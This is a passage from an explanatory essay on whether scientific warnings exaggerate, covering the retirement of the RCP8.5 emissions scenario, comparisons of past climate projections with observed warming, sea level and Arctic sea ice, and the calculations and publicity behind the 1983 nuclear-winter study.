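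The new High scenario is meant to represent the highest emissions that are still plausible. In it, governments abandon current climate policies and the growth of renewable energy slows sharply. The Medium scenario continues the policies of 2025. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn readers not to treat Medium as the most likely future, a mistake some readers made with RCP8.5.

The scenarios published in April were placeholders. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Pielke reported in July that the final version of the High scenario had about a fifth less carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, 3,438 billion tonnes instead of 4,349 billion. The full data came out on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, with these results.

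| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old highest) | 7,600 | 4.7 °C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3 °C |
| Medium | 2,810 | 2.9 °C |
| Very Low | 310 | 1.6 °C |
| SSP1-1.9 (old lowest) | 110 | 1.5 °C |

The 3.3 °C for High is a central estimate, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4 °C. Results from the full climate models may differ. The top of the scenario range also came down for the first time in four generations. The highest scenarios in the previous three all led to between 4.6 and 4.9 °C.

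### "Good riddance"

American politicians had been attacking the scenario for years. In 2018 the White House dismissed a climate report by 13 federal agencies, partly because it included RCP8.5. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring gold-standard science", which listed agencies' use of the scenario as an example of highly misleading science. The order correctly stated that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome. But it also criticized agencies for using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which was its intended purpose.

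On 16 May 2026 Trump greeted the new scenarios on social media with "GOOD RIDDANCE!" He wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", and accused Democrats of using climate activism to scare Americans. The IPCC had made no such admission. The paper was not its own and did not describe any projection as wrong. Pielke, who believes that his newsletter prompted the post, conceded that the president "didn't get everything right". His *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP* reports a more careful response from the *Berliner Zeitung*, which argued that extreme scenarios had played too large a part in public debate for too long, but that this did not make climate research fundamentally wrong.

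### What the replies answer

The IPCC replied that it does not own the scenarios, which refutes Trump's claim about an admission. However, the IPCC had wanted the set that included RCP8.5 and used it prominently in its reports. Who made a scenario also has little to do with whether researchers misused it.

Scientists also replied that scenarios are not forecasts. A projection of what would happen if emissions tripled is not wrong just because emissions do not triple. This answers Trump well, but it does not defend researchers who called the scenario business as usual, because their mistake was to treat it as a forecast. Schmidt accepts that people outside climate modelling made the same mistake. He writes that banks and consultants have used projections "as if they were real predictions", and that people planning for climate change have often assumed that a particular scenario was the most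 likely. He partly blames the roughly ten years it takes to update the scenarios.

Schmidt has a better defence of the scientists who used RCP8.5 to explore what large warming would do. The IPCC described a world 4 °C warmer by averaging the results of models that had reached 4 °C, and in practice enough models reached it only under the highest scenario. Strong warming also stands out more clearly from natural variation, so it is easier to measure how a forest or a river responds. Pielke agrees that extreme scenarios have legitimate uses. He says that tens of thousands of studies relied on the scenarios now judged implausible and need careful reconsideration. That number includes studies that used the scenarios properly, and a fair count of exaggerations would include only those that presented the results as the expected future.

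Schmidt's other example is weaker. When researchers ran models of the Greenland ice sheet with RCP8.5, none simulated as much melting as observers had measured. He suggests that if ice models are not sensitive enough, an unrealistically warm scenario may give a more realistic result. This could happen, but only by luck, because nobody knows whether the two errors are the same size. It would be better to use a realistic scenario and say that the ice models probably underestimate melting.

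King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, gives another common reply, that the scenario has gone because action is making a difference. This is partly true. The gap between the old highest scenario and present policies is about 1.7 °C, and Hausfather and colleagues estimate that real progress accounts for about 0.7 °C of it, or 40%. The rest was never likely to happen. They say nobody can know exactly where the world was heading, but two organisations' estimates from before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, 3.5 and 3.6 °C, support their starting point. They also answer Pielke's story about the boy by pointing out that solar panels did not get cheaper by themselves. Governments paid for early research, and subsidies in Germany and Japan and later investment in China brought the price down.

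Politicians exaggerate their own success if they use the old worst case as the starting point. AEI's *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters* quotes a UN climate text that credits countries with progress from "more than 4 °C according to some projections" to between 2.3 and 2.5 °C. With a starting point of 3.5 °C, the improvement would be about a third smaller. The range of 2.3 to 2.5 °C also assumes that every country fully carries out its latest pledge.

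Scientists have also pointed out that the most hopeful scenarios are gone. Even in the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8 °C before falling. This matters to anyone who took the news as a reason to relax, but it does not offset the change at the top of the range. The lowest figure for 2100 rose by 0.1 °C, while the highest fell by 1.4 °C. Few people had described the lowest scenario, unlike the highest, as business as usual.

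Severe warming remains possible without extreme emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate. Hausfather gives the Medium scenario about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 and a 25% chance by 2150. Studies of a 4 °C world are therefore still useful, as long as they state how likely that much warming is.

The critics are right that many researchers presented RCP8.5, a high-end scenario, as the expected one. Some continued to do so after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi explained in detail in 2017 what was wrong with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Hausfather himself considers this "a reasonable criticism". But this does not show that climate science as a whole leans toward alarm. Assessments by the IPCC and the US government regularly showed RCP8.5 next to milder scenarios, and a mistake about future coal use has no bearing on whether scientists underestimate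 the melting of ice sheets.

### Seventy-nine dates for the apocalypse

Other accusations of exaggeration concern public warnings that named a date. In 2018 the *Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". The magazine *Asterisk* calls this an obvious misrepresentation. The IPCC had found that 2030 was roughly the deadline for limiting warming to 1.5 °C, a target diplomats had chosen. It had not said that catastrophe would begin then.

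David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of a climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. Their university summarised the results in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted disaster. The predicted apocalypse was on average 22 years away in the 11 predictions made before 2000 and 21 years away in the 68 later ones.

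The 48 failures are less damning than they sound. As Rode says, people can only observe such forecasts failing, because nobody would be left to record a success. Some of the forecasts were also conditional. Prince Charles, for example, warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted, and it is hard to tell on the predicted date whether a collapse has become irretrievable. But he announced a new date when the first one passed, so he can't have thought the first was right. The failures are also not independent, since Prince Charles and the biologist Paul Ehrlich each made several of the predictions.

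Scientists made some of these forecasts, and other people made the rest. Of the scientists' forecasts, 81% mentioned some uncertainty, compared with less than half of the others. Since 57% of all 79 forecasts did so, scientists must have made at least about a fifth of them. Ehrlich, one of the two forecasters Rode and Fischbeck single out, is a scientist, although he studies butterflies and populations rather than the climate. He called some of his predictions of environmental collapse nearly certain.

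Campaigners and other non-scientists were more likely than scientists to predict a date for disaster without mentioning uncertainty, but some scientists did it too. The public probably heard these forecasts most often, because they produced more results in internet searches than forecasts that mentioned uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck think the weak point in such forecasts is usually the step from a physical change to its consequences. For instance, the sea may rise as predicted without causing an apocalyptic flood if people build defences. They advise scientists to make regular, short-term forecasts of many climate variables and to state the uncertainty each time, so that the public can check their accuracy.

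## How climate projections compare with what happened

Some climate projections are now more than fifty years old, so researchers can check whether they were mostly too alarming or too mild. Projections of global temperature have been about right on average, but several important projections underestimated ice melt.

### Emissions and response

A temperature projection can be wrong because the researchers assumed the wrong emissions, or because their model warmed too much or too little for a given amount of emissions. A fair comparison separates the two errors, because modellers are responsible for how their model responds to emissions but cannot foresee the economic growth, inventions or treaties that affect them.

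Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. They compared the temperatures directly, and they also compared the response, which is the amount of warming for each unit of heating. Heating here means the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences add. The two comparisons are linked by

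projected warming / actual warming = (projected heating / actual heating) × (projected response / actual response).

In 1988, James Hansen's group projected warming under three scenarios: A, with high emissions; C, with drastic emissions cuts; and B, a middle scenario they called "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Scenario B gave about 54% more warming between 1988 and 2017 than thermometers recorded. Its radiative forcing, the heating that drives warming, also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because the group expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Governments later phased out many halocarbons to protect the ozone layer. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model warmed roughly 21% too much for the forcing it received.

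Part of that 21% arises because the modelled trend uses air temperature everywhere, while the measured trend uses water temperature over the oceans, which lowers it by about 7%. Allowing for this leaves about 13%. Nobody knows the actual heating precisely, and Hausfather and colleagues judge the response in scenario B to be consistent with the measurements. The remaining error is in the direction expected from a model with a climate sensitivity of 4.2 °C.

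Hansen's model exaggerated only a little if it is judged by its response, which is the fair test of a model. His warning can reasonably be judged by the temperatures, because he presented scenario B as the most plausible and most listeners would have remembered the temperatures. By that standard, the warning was too strong by about half.

### Temperature

Of the 17 projections, 10 gave warming consistent with the measurements, meaning the difference was within the 95% margin of error. Four gave too much warming and three gave too little. These seven include Hansen's scenarios A and C, which were deliberately extreme. Without them, three projections were too warm and two were too cool, so the errors don't clearly lean in either direction. When Hausfather and colleagues compared the responses instead, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

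"Consistent" is a lenient standard when the margin of error is wide, so they also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than assuming the temperature would not change. The average was 0.69. The projection from the IPCC's 2001 report scored 0.81, but the period was so short that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98. The 17 projections are not independent tests, since five come from two papers by Hansen's group.

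A projection can also score well on temperature despite mistakes. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for response. Like several others at the time, Mitchell assumed that the air would warm at once, without the delay caused by the oceans absorbing heat, which made the response too strong. He also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the heating too weak, and the two errors roughly cancelled. J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection did well on both measures, though RealClimate calls even that success "somewhat fortuitous".

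A 1971 paper by S. I. Rasool and Stephen Schneider projected too little warming and received the lowest temperature score, 0.19. Rasool later suggested that some scientists stressed the worst case to impress funders, and critics later treated Schneider as a prime example of an alarmist.

Hansen's group has also erred in both directions. In 1981 it published a projection with fast-growing emissions that gave about 20% less warming between 1970 and 2016 than actually occurred, according to Skeptical Science's *How well have climate models projected global warming?*

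The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued as usual. Roger Pielke found in 2008 that this and the report's sea-level projection were both too high. The main reason was that the heating the report assumed grew 55% faster than the real heating. The warming it projected for a given amount of heating was consistent with the measurements.

Brysse and colleagues relied on Pielke's comparison and on a 2007 paper by Stefan Rahmstorf and others, who checked the projections in the IPCC's 2001 report. Rahmstorf's group found that the world had warmed by 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the projected range. This is weak evidence of understatement, because natural variation can easily shift a 16-year trend, and surface warming slowed for several years afterwards. Brysse and colleagues also used *The Copenhagen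 Diagnosis* (2009), a review of new research, which found that the 25-year temperature trend agreed with the models.

Some of the models behind the IPCC's 2021 report overestimated warming. Their climate sensitivity was above 5 °C, and they raised the models' average warming rate to about 25% above the observed rate over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. The IPCC noticed the problem before it published the report, and gave more weight to models that reproduced past temperatures well instead of averaging them all equally, as it had done before.

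Whether 2025 was warmer than projected depends on which of the two averages one uses. Hausfather puts that year at 1.44 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, which almost exactly matches the simple average of the models. Measured temperatures had mostly been a little below that average for two decades. But 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all warmer than the central estimate of the IPCC's weighted projection, though generally within its range. Critics can therefore cite the 25% to argue that the models predict too much warming, or the last three years to argue that the IPCC predicts too little.

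Forecasts for the year ahead have recently been too low. Temperatures in 2023 were well above that January's forecasts, those in 2024 were near the top of the predictions, and those in 2025 were slightly above three of the four forecasts that Hausfather compares. In January 2026 he gave that year only a very small chance of setting a record, and that estimate now looks too low as well. Two strong El Niños explain much of this, and forecasters can seldom tell in January how strong an El Niño will be by the end of the year.

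### Sea level

In 1996 the IPCC projected that sea level would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and their colleagues compared this projection with satellite measurements, which show a rise of about 9 centimetres. Törnqvist was "quite amazed" that such crude models had done so well, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*.

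The IPCC's projection of total sea-level rise was only about 1 centimetre too low, partly because its errors offset each other. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so its projections for seawater expansion, mountain glaciers and water stored on land must together have been at least 1 centimetre too high.

The 1996 projection missed most of the sea level rise that came from ice sheets. *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget* attributes 17% of the rise between 1993 and 2023 to Greenland and 13% to Antarctica, together nearly 3 of the 9 centimetres. Scientists in 1996 knew little about how warm seawater could destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has flowed into the ocean faster than they foresaw. There is no reason to expect the errors to keep cancelling, because ice loss can speed up much more than the other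 contributions to sea level rise.

The IPCC did worse in 2001, when it projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Rahmstorf's group found that it had risen by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* gave a similar figure and said it was about 80% above past IPCC predictions. These findings are some of the best evidence Brysse and colleagues had for their argument.

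The measurements have since changed a little. *Improved closure* puts the average rate of sea-level rise from 1993 to 2023 at 3.41 millimetres a year and finds that the rate increased by about 0.83 millimetres a year each decade. If the acceleration was steady, the rate between 1993 and 2006 was only about 2.7 millimetres a year. That figure is uncertain by several tenths of a millimetre, but the 2001 projection probably underestimated the rise by less than Rahmstorf's group thought. The IPCC's 2013 projections have so far been slightly too high, at about 4 millimetres a year for 2007–2022 against a measured 3.7.

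### Arctic sea ice

Arctic sea ice reflects sunlight, though it hardly affects sea level because it floats. Satellites have measured it since 1979, and it reaches its smallest extent each September. In *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time*, Gavin Schmidt (2025) compared the September trend with three generations of climate models. The models used for the IPCC's 2007 report simulated an average loss of 4.5% per decade, while the real Arctic lost 11% per decade between 1979 and 2024. Only 5 of the 46 model runs showed a loss of more than 10% per decade. Schmidt calls these projections "terrible" and blames coarse resolution, oversimplified ice physics and errors in the simulated ocean.

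The next generation of models simulated a loss of 8% per decade. The latest simulates a loss of 11%, compared with a measured 13%, but these two figures are for the ice's area, which has shrunk slightly faster than its extent. This is an improvement but a weak test of forecasting, because the developers already knew about the earlier failures and most of the period had passed when they ran the models.

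The gap between models and measurements was most striking after the record low ice of 2007 and 2012. A few scientists, notably Peter Wadhams and Wiesław Masłowski, extrapolated the steep decline and predicted an almost ice-free September by 2013 or 2016. Other scientists criticised these predictions at the time, and the ice did not disappear. Schmidt suggests that such forecasts are perhaps to be expected when the standard models aren't credible.

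The loss then slowed. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found no statistically significant decline in September ice between 2005 and 2024. The trend was four or five times smaller than in the fastest 20 years, from 1993 to 2012. In climate model simulations, the chance of a pause like this is nearly 20%, though it ranges from zero to about 40% in individual models. According to several studies the paper cites, natural variation contributed at least as much as human influence to the rapid loss of the 2000s. The early models therefore projected too slow a loss partly because their physics was wrong and partly because natural variation sped up the actual loss.

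The slowdown in Arctic sea-ice loss affected every month of the year, but it did not last in winter. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026) report in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* that the 20-year winter trend became significant again when they added two more winters. The 30-year trend had shown a decline throughout.

| Quantity | Projection | Outcome | Direction of error |
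|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, 1988–2017 | Hansen's middle scenario of 1988 | About a third less than projected | Too high |
| Rate of warming | IPCC 1990: 0.3 °C per decade | About 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s | Too high |
| Warming over the past 55 years | Simple average of the models of the early 2020s | About a fifth less than the models | Too high |
| Sea-level rise over 30 years | IPCC 1996: almost 8 cm | About 9 cm | Slightly too low |
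| Ice sheets' part of that rise | IPCC 1996: probably under 1 cm | More than 2 cm above the projection | Too low |
| Sea-level rise, 1993–2006 | IPCC 2001: under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year, or about 2.7 on newer figures | Too low |
| Loss of September sea ice, 1979–2024 | Models for IPCC 2007: 4.5% per decade | 11% per decade | Too low |
| Loss of September sea ice | Wadhams and Masłowski: almost all by 2013 or 2016 | Ice remains | Too high |

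### Choosing the report, the dates and the quantity

Readers can use the table to argue for either exaggeration or understatement, depending on which IPCC report they start with. The 1990 report overstated both warming and sea level rise, while the 2001 report understated sea level rise. Brysse and colleagues mention the 1990 errors but base their conclusion on the three reports that followed.

The choice of dates matters as much. Hansen's Scenario B projected 54% more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, covers 1984 to the present and gives a warming rate of 0.29 °C per decade for the scenario and 0.23 °C observed, a difference of 26%. The two comparisons also use different temperature records, but the hot years since 2017 have clearly brought observed warming closer to Hansen's projection.

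Brysse and colleagues wrote when several trends looked especially bad. September sea ice fell to a record low in 2012, the year they revised their paper. They also noted that carbon dioxide emissions had followed the highest scenarios of the time, and took this as another sign of underestimation. Emissions growth later slowed. A 2009 US National Research Council report, which they also cite, said the IPCC might have been too conservative about emissions, temperature and sea level. Of these three, only sea level still looks like a clear underestimate.

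Besides the evidence from ice, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* reported that rainfall in already rainy regions had increased faster than predicted, and that the upper ocean had taken up 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than scientists had previously calculated. But the ocean heat figure corrects an estimate of the past, not a forecast.

### Did scientists get climate change "so wrong"?

In November 2019 the *New York Times* published "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", an opinion article in which the writer Eugene Linden argued that scientists had long underestimated how fast the climate would change. Several scientists reviewed the article for a fact-checking site and rejected this claim (Science Feedback, *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*).

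Linden had written that the IPCC's 1990 report predicted climate change would arrive "at a stately pace". Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, replied by quoting the report's prediction of 0.3 °C per decade, faster than any change in the past 10,000 years. Linden had also written that the report called the Antarctic ice sheets stable, but it described West Antarctica as "of special concern", though it called a major outflow of ice unlikely within a century. Amber Kerr, of the University of California, Davis, thought most of Linden's individual facts were correct but that he had picked the predictions that turned out too low. Her counterexample was an educated guess by Hansen and others in 1979 of about 3 °C of warming by 2035.

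Summer Praetorius, a geologist, objected to his use of recent heatwaves and hurricanes. Scientists can estimate how the odds of such events will change, but nobody can predict a particular heatwave decades ahead, so failing to predict one is not an underestimate.

The reviewers accepted part of Linden's case. Berg agreed that sea ice and the ice sheets had melted faster than early predictions, and explained that the predictions were "very cautious" because scientists knew so little about the ice. Lauren Simkins of the University of Virginia found most of the science in the article accurate. The reviewers were defending their own profession, but the temperature record supports them, and Linden's argument would have been stronger if he had written only about ice.

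### What would confirm a bias toward understatement

To show that scientists lean toward milder estimates, researchers would need to choose projections covering different kinds of harm before looking at the outcomes, and correct each projection for the emissions it assumed. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least seven of ten independent projections would be too mild by chance about one time in six. At least nine would be too mild about one time in a hundred.

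Even if nine out of ten estimates proved too mild, a shared gap in knowledge could explain it. To attribute this to caution, researchers would also have to show that the published estimates were milder than the evidence available at the time, for example because an assessment gave a figure below the middle of the studies it reviewed. There is no such evidence for the projections of Arctic sea ice, although they are among the clearest underestimates. Nearly all the model runs lost ice too slowly, so the IPCC did not choose a cautious figure from a set of alarming ones. A dislike of drama could still have influenced the modellers if they scrutinised runs with rapid ice loss more than others, but nobody has shown that they did.

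A bias should also persist from one report to the next, whereas scientists usually correct honest mistakes. The sea-ice models have improved with each generation, and the IPCC's sea-level projections went from clearly too low in 2001 to slightly too high in 2013. So far this looks more like ordinary correction than a lasting bias.

Hurricanes are a useful comparison because they are frightening and hard to predict but have little to do with ice. If scientists avoided drama whenever the evidence was thin, the IPCC should have been especially mild about hurricanes. In 2007 it judged that intense hurricane activity would "likely" keep increasing. In 2010, ten experts with a wide range of views reviewed the question and made a slightly weaker claim, that the strongest storms were "more likely than not" to become substantially more frequent.

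## How the nuclear-winter warning of 1983 was made and released

The warning of nuclear winter cannot be tested without a nuclear war, so the only way to judge it is to examine the calculation behind it, which began with a paper about smoke.

In 1982 *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, devoted an issue to the aftermath of a nuclear war. Paul Crutzen, who directed the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in West Germany, and the American chemist John Birks wrote about the atmosphere. Earlier studies had dealt with fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. According to *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review by Levi and Rothman in *Physics Today*, a few reports from the 1960s had mentioned that smoke might affect the climate, but nobody had estimated how much.

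Crutzen and Birks estimated what would happen if a war set fire to a million square kilometres of forest. In a passage that AZ Quotes reproduces, they wrote that smoke from the fires would cut noon sunlight at the ground by a factor of at least two and possibly more than a hundred. They suspected that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke than forests. But they did not address how much the surface would cool, as Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) note in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*

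### Two imagined wars

Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist at a research company in Los Angeles, read the paper and saw that losing so much sunlight could make temperatures plunge. He worked out the consequences with Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack of NASA's Ames Research Center and with Carl Sagan, a Cornell astronomer famous for the television series *Cosmos*. The five, later known as TTAPS, had studied other things that darken the sky, such as Martian dust storms, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter".

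They began by imagining several dozen wars. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, described five of them. The two that attracted the most attention were a 5,000-megaton "baseline" war (a megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT) and a much smaller attack on cities alone. The cooling times in the table come from Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article that explains the method in detail.

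| | Baseline war | Attack on cities |
|---|---|---|
| Total yield | 5,000 megatons | 100 megatons |
| Number of explosions | 10,400 | 1,000 |
| Share of yield aimed at cities and industry | 20% | 100% |
| Share of yield exploded at the surface | 57% | None |
| Smoke | About 225 teragrams | About 60% as much |
| Average land temperature | −23 °C after three weeks, below freezing for three months | Below freezing for two months |

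Explosions at the surface throw dust into the stratosphere, while explosions in the air over cities start fires. TTAPS found that smoke caused the sudden cold and dust prolonged it. In a war that produced dust but no smoke, the temperature fell by at most 7 °C but was still several degrees below normal after 300 days.

### Five numbers multiplied together

The amount of soot comes from a chain of multiplications:

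soot injection = area burned × fuel per area × share burned × soot yield × share lofted.

The soot yield is the fraction of burned material that turns into soot, and the share lofted is the fraction of that soot that escapes the rain that large fires often produce. TTAPS applied the chain to all smoke, which contains oily matter as well as soot. Levi and Rothman list the values. For the outer parts of cities, which produced more than half the smoke, TTAPS assumed that fires covered 228,000 square kilometres, with 30,000 tonnes of fuel on each square kilometre. Half the fuel burned, 4.5% of that became fine smoke, and 75% of the smoke escaped the rain. The product is about 115 million tonnes, or 115 teragrams. Forests added 81 teragrams, city centres 14 and smouldering fires the rest.

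None of the five numbers was known accurately. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, and all five errors went the same way, the result could be too high or too low by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32. For the outer cities, the lower extreme is 3.6 teragrams. The upper extreme is only about 21 times the estimate, because no more than 100% of the smoke can escape the rain.

Errors seldom all go in the same direction. If each number is equally likely to be double or half the true value, and the five errors are independent, the result will be wrong by a factor of 32 only one time in 16, by a factor of 8 five times in 16, and by a factor of 2 the other ten times. So even modest uncertainty about each step leaves a good chance that the result is badly wrong.

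Levi and Rothman chose a range for each number from the evidence available in 1985 and combined the ranges in a similar way. Their total ran from 4 to 318 teragrams. The TTAPS total falls within this range, but TTAPS assumed a burned city area at the very top of Levi and Rothman's range. Burning so large an area would have required the two sides to spread their weapons evenly over nearly every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. Levi and Rothman thought this very improbable, since war planners might aim dozens of warheads at targets within one city.

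The result for the attack on cities alone depends even more on the assumptions. According to Sagan, the attack burned the centres of 100 major cities in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, but Levi and Rothman calculated that the burned area equalled about a tenth of the urban area of about 1,000 cities. TTAPS had also doubled its baseline figures for the fuel in city centres and the share of a city that counts as its centre, and more than doubled the figure for smoke from each tonne of fuel. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline assumptions would have.

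Under the baseline assumptions, the 100-megaton attack would therefore have made only about 15 teragrams of smoke. Sagan put the threshold for severe climatic effects at about 100 teragrams. The study's most surprising result, that a hundred megatons might be enough to cause a nuclear winter, depended on those changes to the baseline assumptions.

### From smoke to darkness

The next step was to calculate how much sunlight the smoke would block. Scientists describe the thickness of a cloud of smoke by its optical depth, *τ*, which is the mass of smoke above each square metre multiplied by how strongly each gram absorbs light. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is

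e^(−*τ*/cos *θ*),

where *θ* is the angle between the sun and the vertical. Levi and Rothman give an absorption optical depth of 1.6 for 210 teragrams of smoke spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. The formula then gives these results for that amount, for a tenth of it and for twice as much, ignoring dust and scattered light.

| Smoke | Optical depth | Light getting through, sun overhead | Light getting through, sun 30° above the horizon |
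|---|---|---|---|
| 21 teragrams | 0.16 | 85% | 73% |
| 210 teragrams | 1.6 | 20% | 4% |
| 420 teragrams | 3.2 | 4% | 0.2% |

The TTAPS paper, *Nuclear winter* (1983), reported that average light could fall to a few percent of normal in many wars of several thousand megatons. Overestimating the smoke would change this conclusion much more than underestimating it. If TTAPS had overestimated the smoke tenfold, the real result would be a haze, whereas if they had underestimated it by half, the days would be darker still, but crops would fail even at the light levels the paper reported.

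How cold the ground gets depends on the height of the smoke as well as on how much sunlight it blocks. Soot absorbs sunlight but lets most of the ground's heat escape as infrared radiation, the reverse of what greenhouse gases do. Levi and Rothman illustrate the effect of height with a very simple model of a planet whose surface is normally at 30 °C. A layer of soot cools the surface to −39 °C if it lies above the greenhouse gases, but only to 9 °C if it lies below them, because the gases then trap the heat that the soot gives off.

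TTAPS calculated the cooling with a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air. In the model, temperature, smoke and dust vary with height but not from place to place. TTAPS assumed that the smoke spread over the whole hemisphere immediately.

### No oceans and no winds

The model's column represented air over dry land, so it left out the stored heat that oceans would release and the winds that would carry it inland. TTAPS estimated separately that the oceans would make the cooling about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts. A drop of 35 °C would then become about 25 °C inland and 10 °C on the coast. The inland drop would still be disastrous, since Sagan reported that a fall of 12 to 15 °C was enough to end wheat and corn production in the United States.

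Sagan told his readers about the correction but did not apply it to the temperatures he discussed, explaining that he wanted "a small margin of safety". Engineers do much the same when designing bridges, but a reader who wants to know what will probably happen needs the best estimate, and TTAPS already had one for the oceans. Sagan also left out two effects that could make the cold last longer. The upper air might be too dry for rain to remove the smoke, and warm air above cold ground would keep the smoke from mixing downward.

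Without winds, the model also could not show gaps in the smoke. If the 210 teragrams covered only half the hemisphere, then with the sun overhead, 4% of the light would reach the ground in that half and all of it would reach the ground in the other. The average would be 52%, compared with 20% if the smoke were spread evenly. Such gaps would not last long. In a later model from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, smoke from a few separate sources had spread almost evenly after about a month.

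Another missing process worked in the opposite direction. Sunlight heats smoke and makes it rise, so some of it ends up above the rain. In a three-dimensional model that Levi and Rothman describe, this left ten times as much smoke in the air after three weeks for a war in July.

### The review, the magazine and the conference

*Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr, 2024) reports that TTAPS circulated a long version of their study in March 1983. Pollack and Toon faced some pressure at NASA not to present it. From 22 to 26 April, almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to review the findings, and 40 biologists considered how the cold and darkness would affect living things. The biologists concluded that there might be no survivors in the Northern Hemisphere and that they could not rule out human extinction.

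In the same month, the organisers of a planned public conference hired the public-relations firm Porter & Novelli. Reason takes this from an interview with the firm's chairman, who said the campaign eventually cost $100,000 and included approaches to *Parade* magazine and a television talk show.

The public first read about nuclear winter on 30 October, in an article by Sagan in *Parade*, which came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. The conference ran in Washington from 31 October to 1 November. On its first day, ABC News told viewers that Sagan and more than 100 other scientists had found the long-term effects "much worse than anyone has predicted so far", as a clip from Retro Report shows. *Science* did not publish the TTAPS paper until 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article.

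Critics later attacked this order of events, although specialists had had time to examine the study. By August, scientists at Livermore could discuss its assumptions about fuel and smoke line by line. But a scientist who first heard of nuclear winter from *Parade*, and had not received the privately circulated version, could not check the numbers until Christmas, by which time the conclusion was already famous.

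Sagan's essay appeared in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Reason places it soon after the *Science* paper, but the essay lists that paper as "in press", so Sagan had finished writing it before the paper came out. He thanked more than thirty people for discussing or reviewing drafts, including the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of nuclear weapons.

### Sagan's case for deep cuts

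Sagan began the essay by stating that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than claims about less important matters. He knew that policymakers had dismissed earlier talk of human extinction as alarmist, and he wanted to show that this prediction was different. He cited the April review, half a dozen other calculations that confirmed the results, and a National Academy of Sciences panel that he said had reached similar conclusions.

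The calculations gave weaker support than they seem to. Levi and Rothman report that the other early climate models assumed about the same amount of smoke as TTAPS, or more. The models could therefore be used to test whether that much smoke would cool the Earth, but not whether a war would produce it. The smoke was the most uncertain part of the argument, and the rule about evidence applied to it as much as to the climate.

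Sagan also wrote that in such a grave matter "it is wise to contemplate the worst", especially when its probability is not extremely small. This can be consistent with his opening rule, despite the apparent conflict, because someone may need strong evidence before asserting that a war would cause a nuclear winter but much weaker evidence before acting to prevent one. The cost-loss rule also supports acting on weaker evidence when the loss is enormous. Sagan thought it was, because he estimated that extinction would prevent the births of some 500 trillion people who might otherwise live over the next ten million years.

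His main policy argument rested on a threshold of roughly 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads (those aimed at an enemy's homeland), above which he thought a nuclear winter became possible. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000, so everyone's safety depended on every leader acting responsibly and every computer working properly. Below the threshold, he argued, no accident, misjudgement or mad leader could cause a nuclear winter, though a war could still kill many millions.

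A surprise attack would also make less sense. Sagan estimated that destroying the other side's missiles, bombers and command posts would take at least 2,200 warheads, enough to cross the threshold for nuclear winter. The attacker's own people could then freeze and starve even if the victim never fired back.

He considered less drastic remedies and found problems with each of them:

- Treaties against targeting cities would be impossible to verify, because either side could change a missile's target an hour after an inspection.
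- Small, accurate warheads that burrow underground would make little smoke, but they would be ideal for a surprise attack.
- Shelters would have to keep people alive for months, and would do nothing for countries outside the war.
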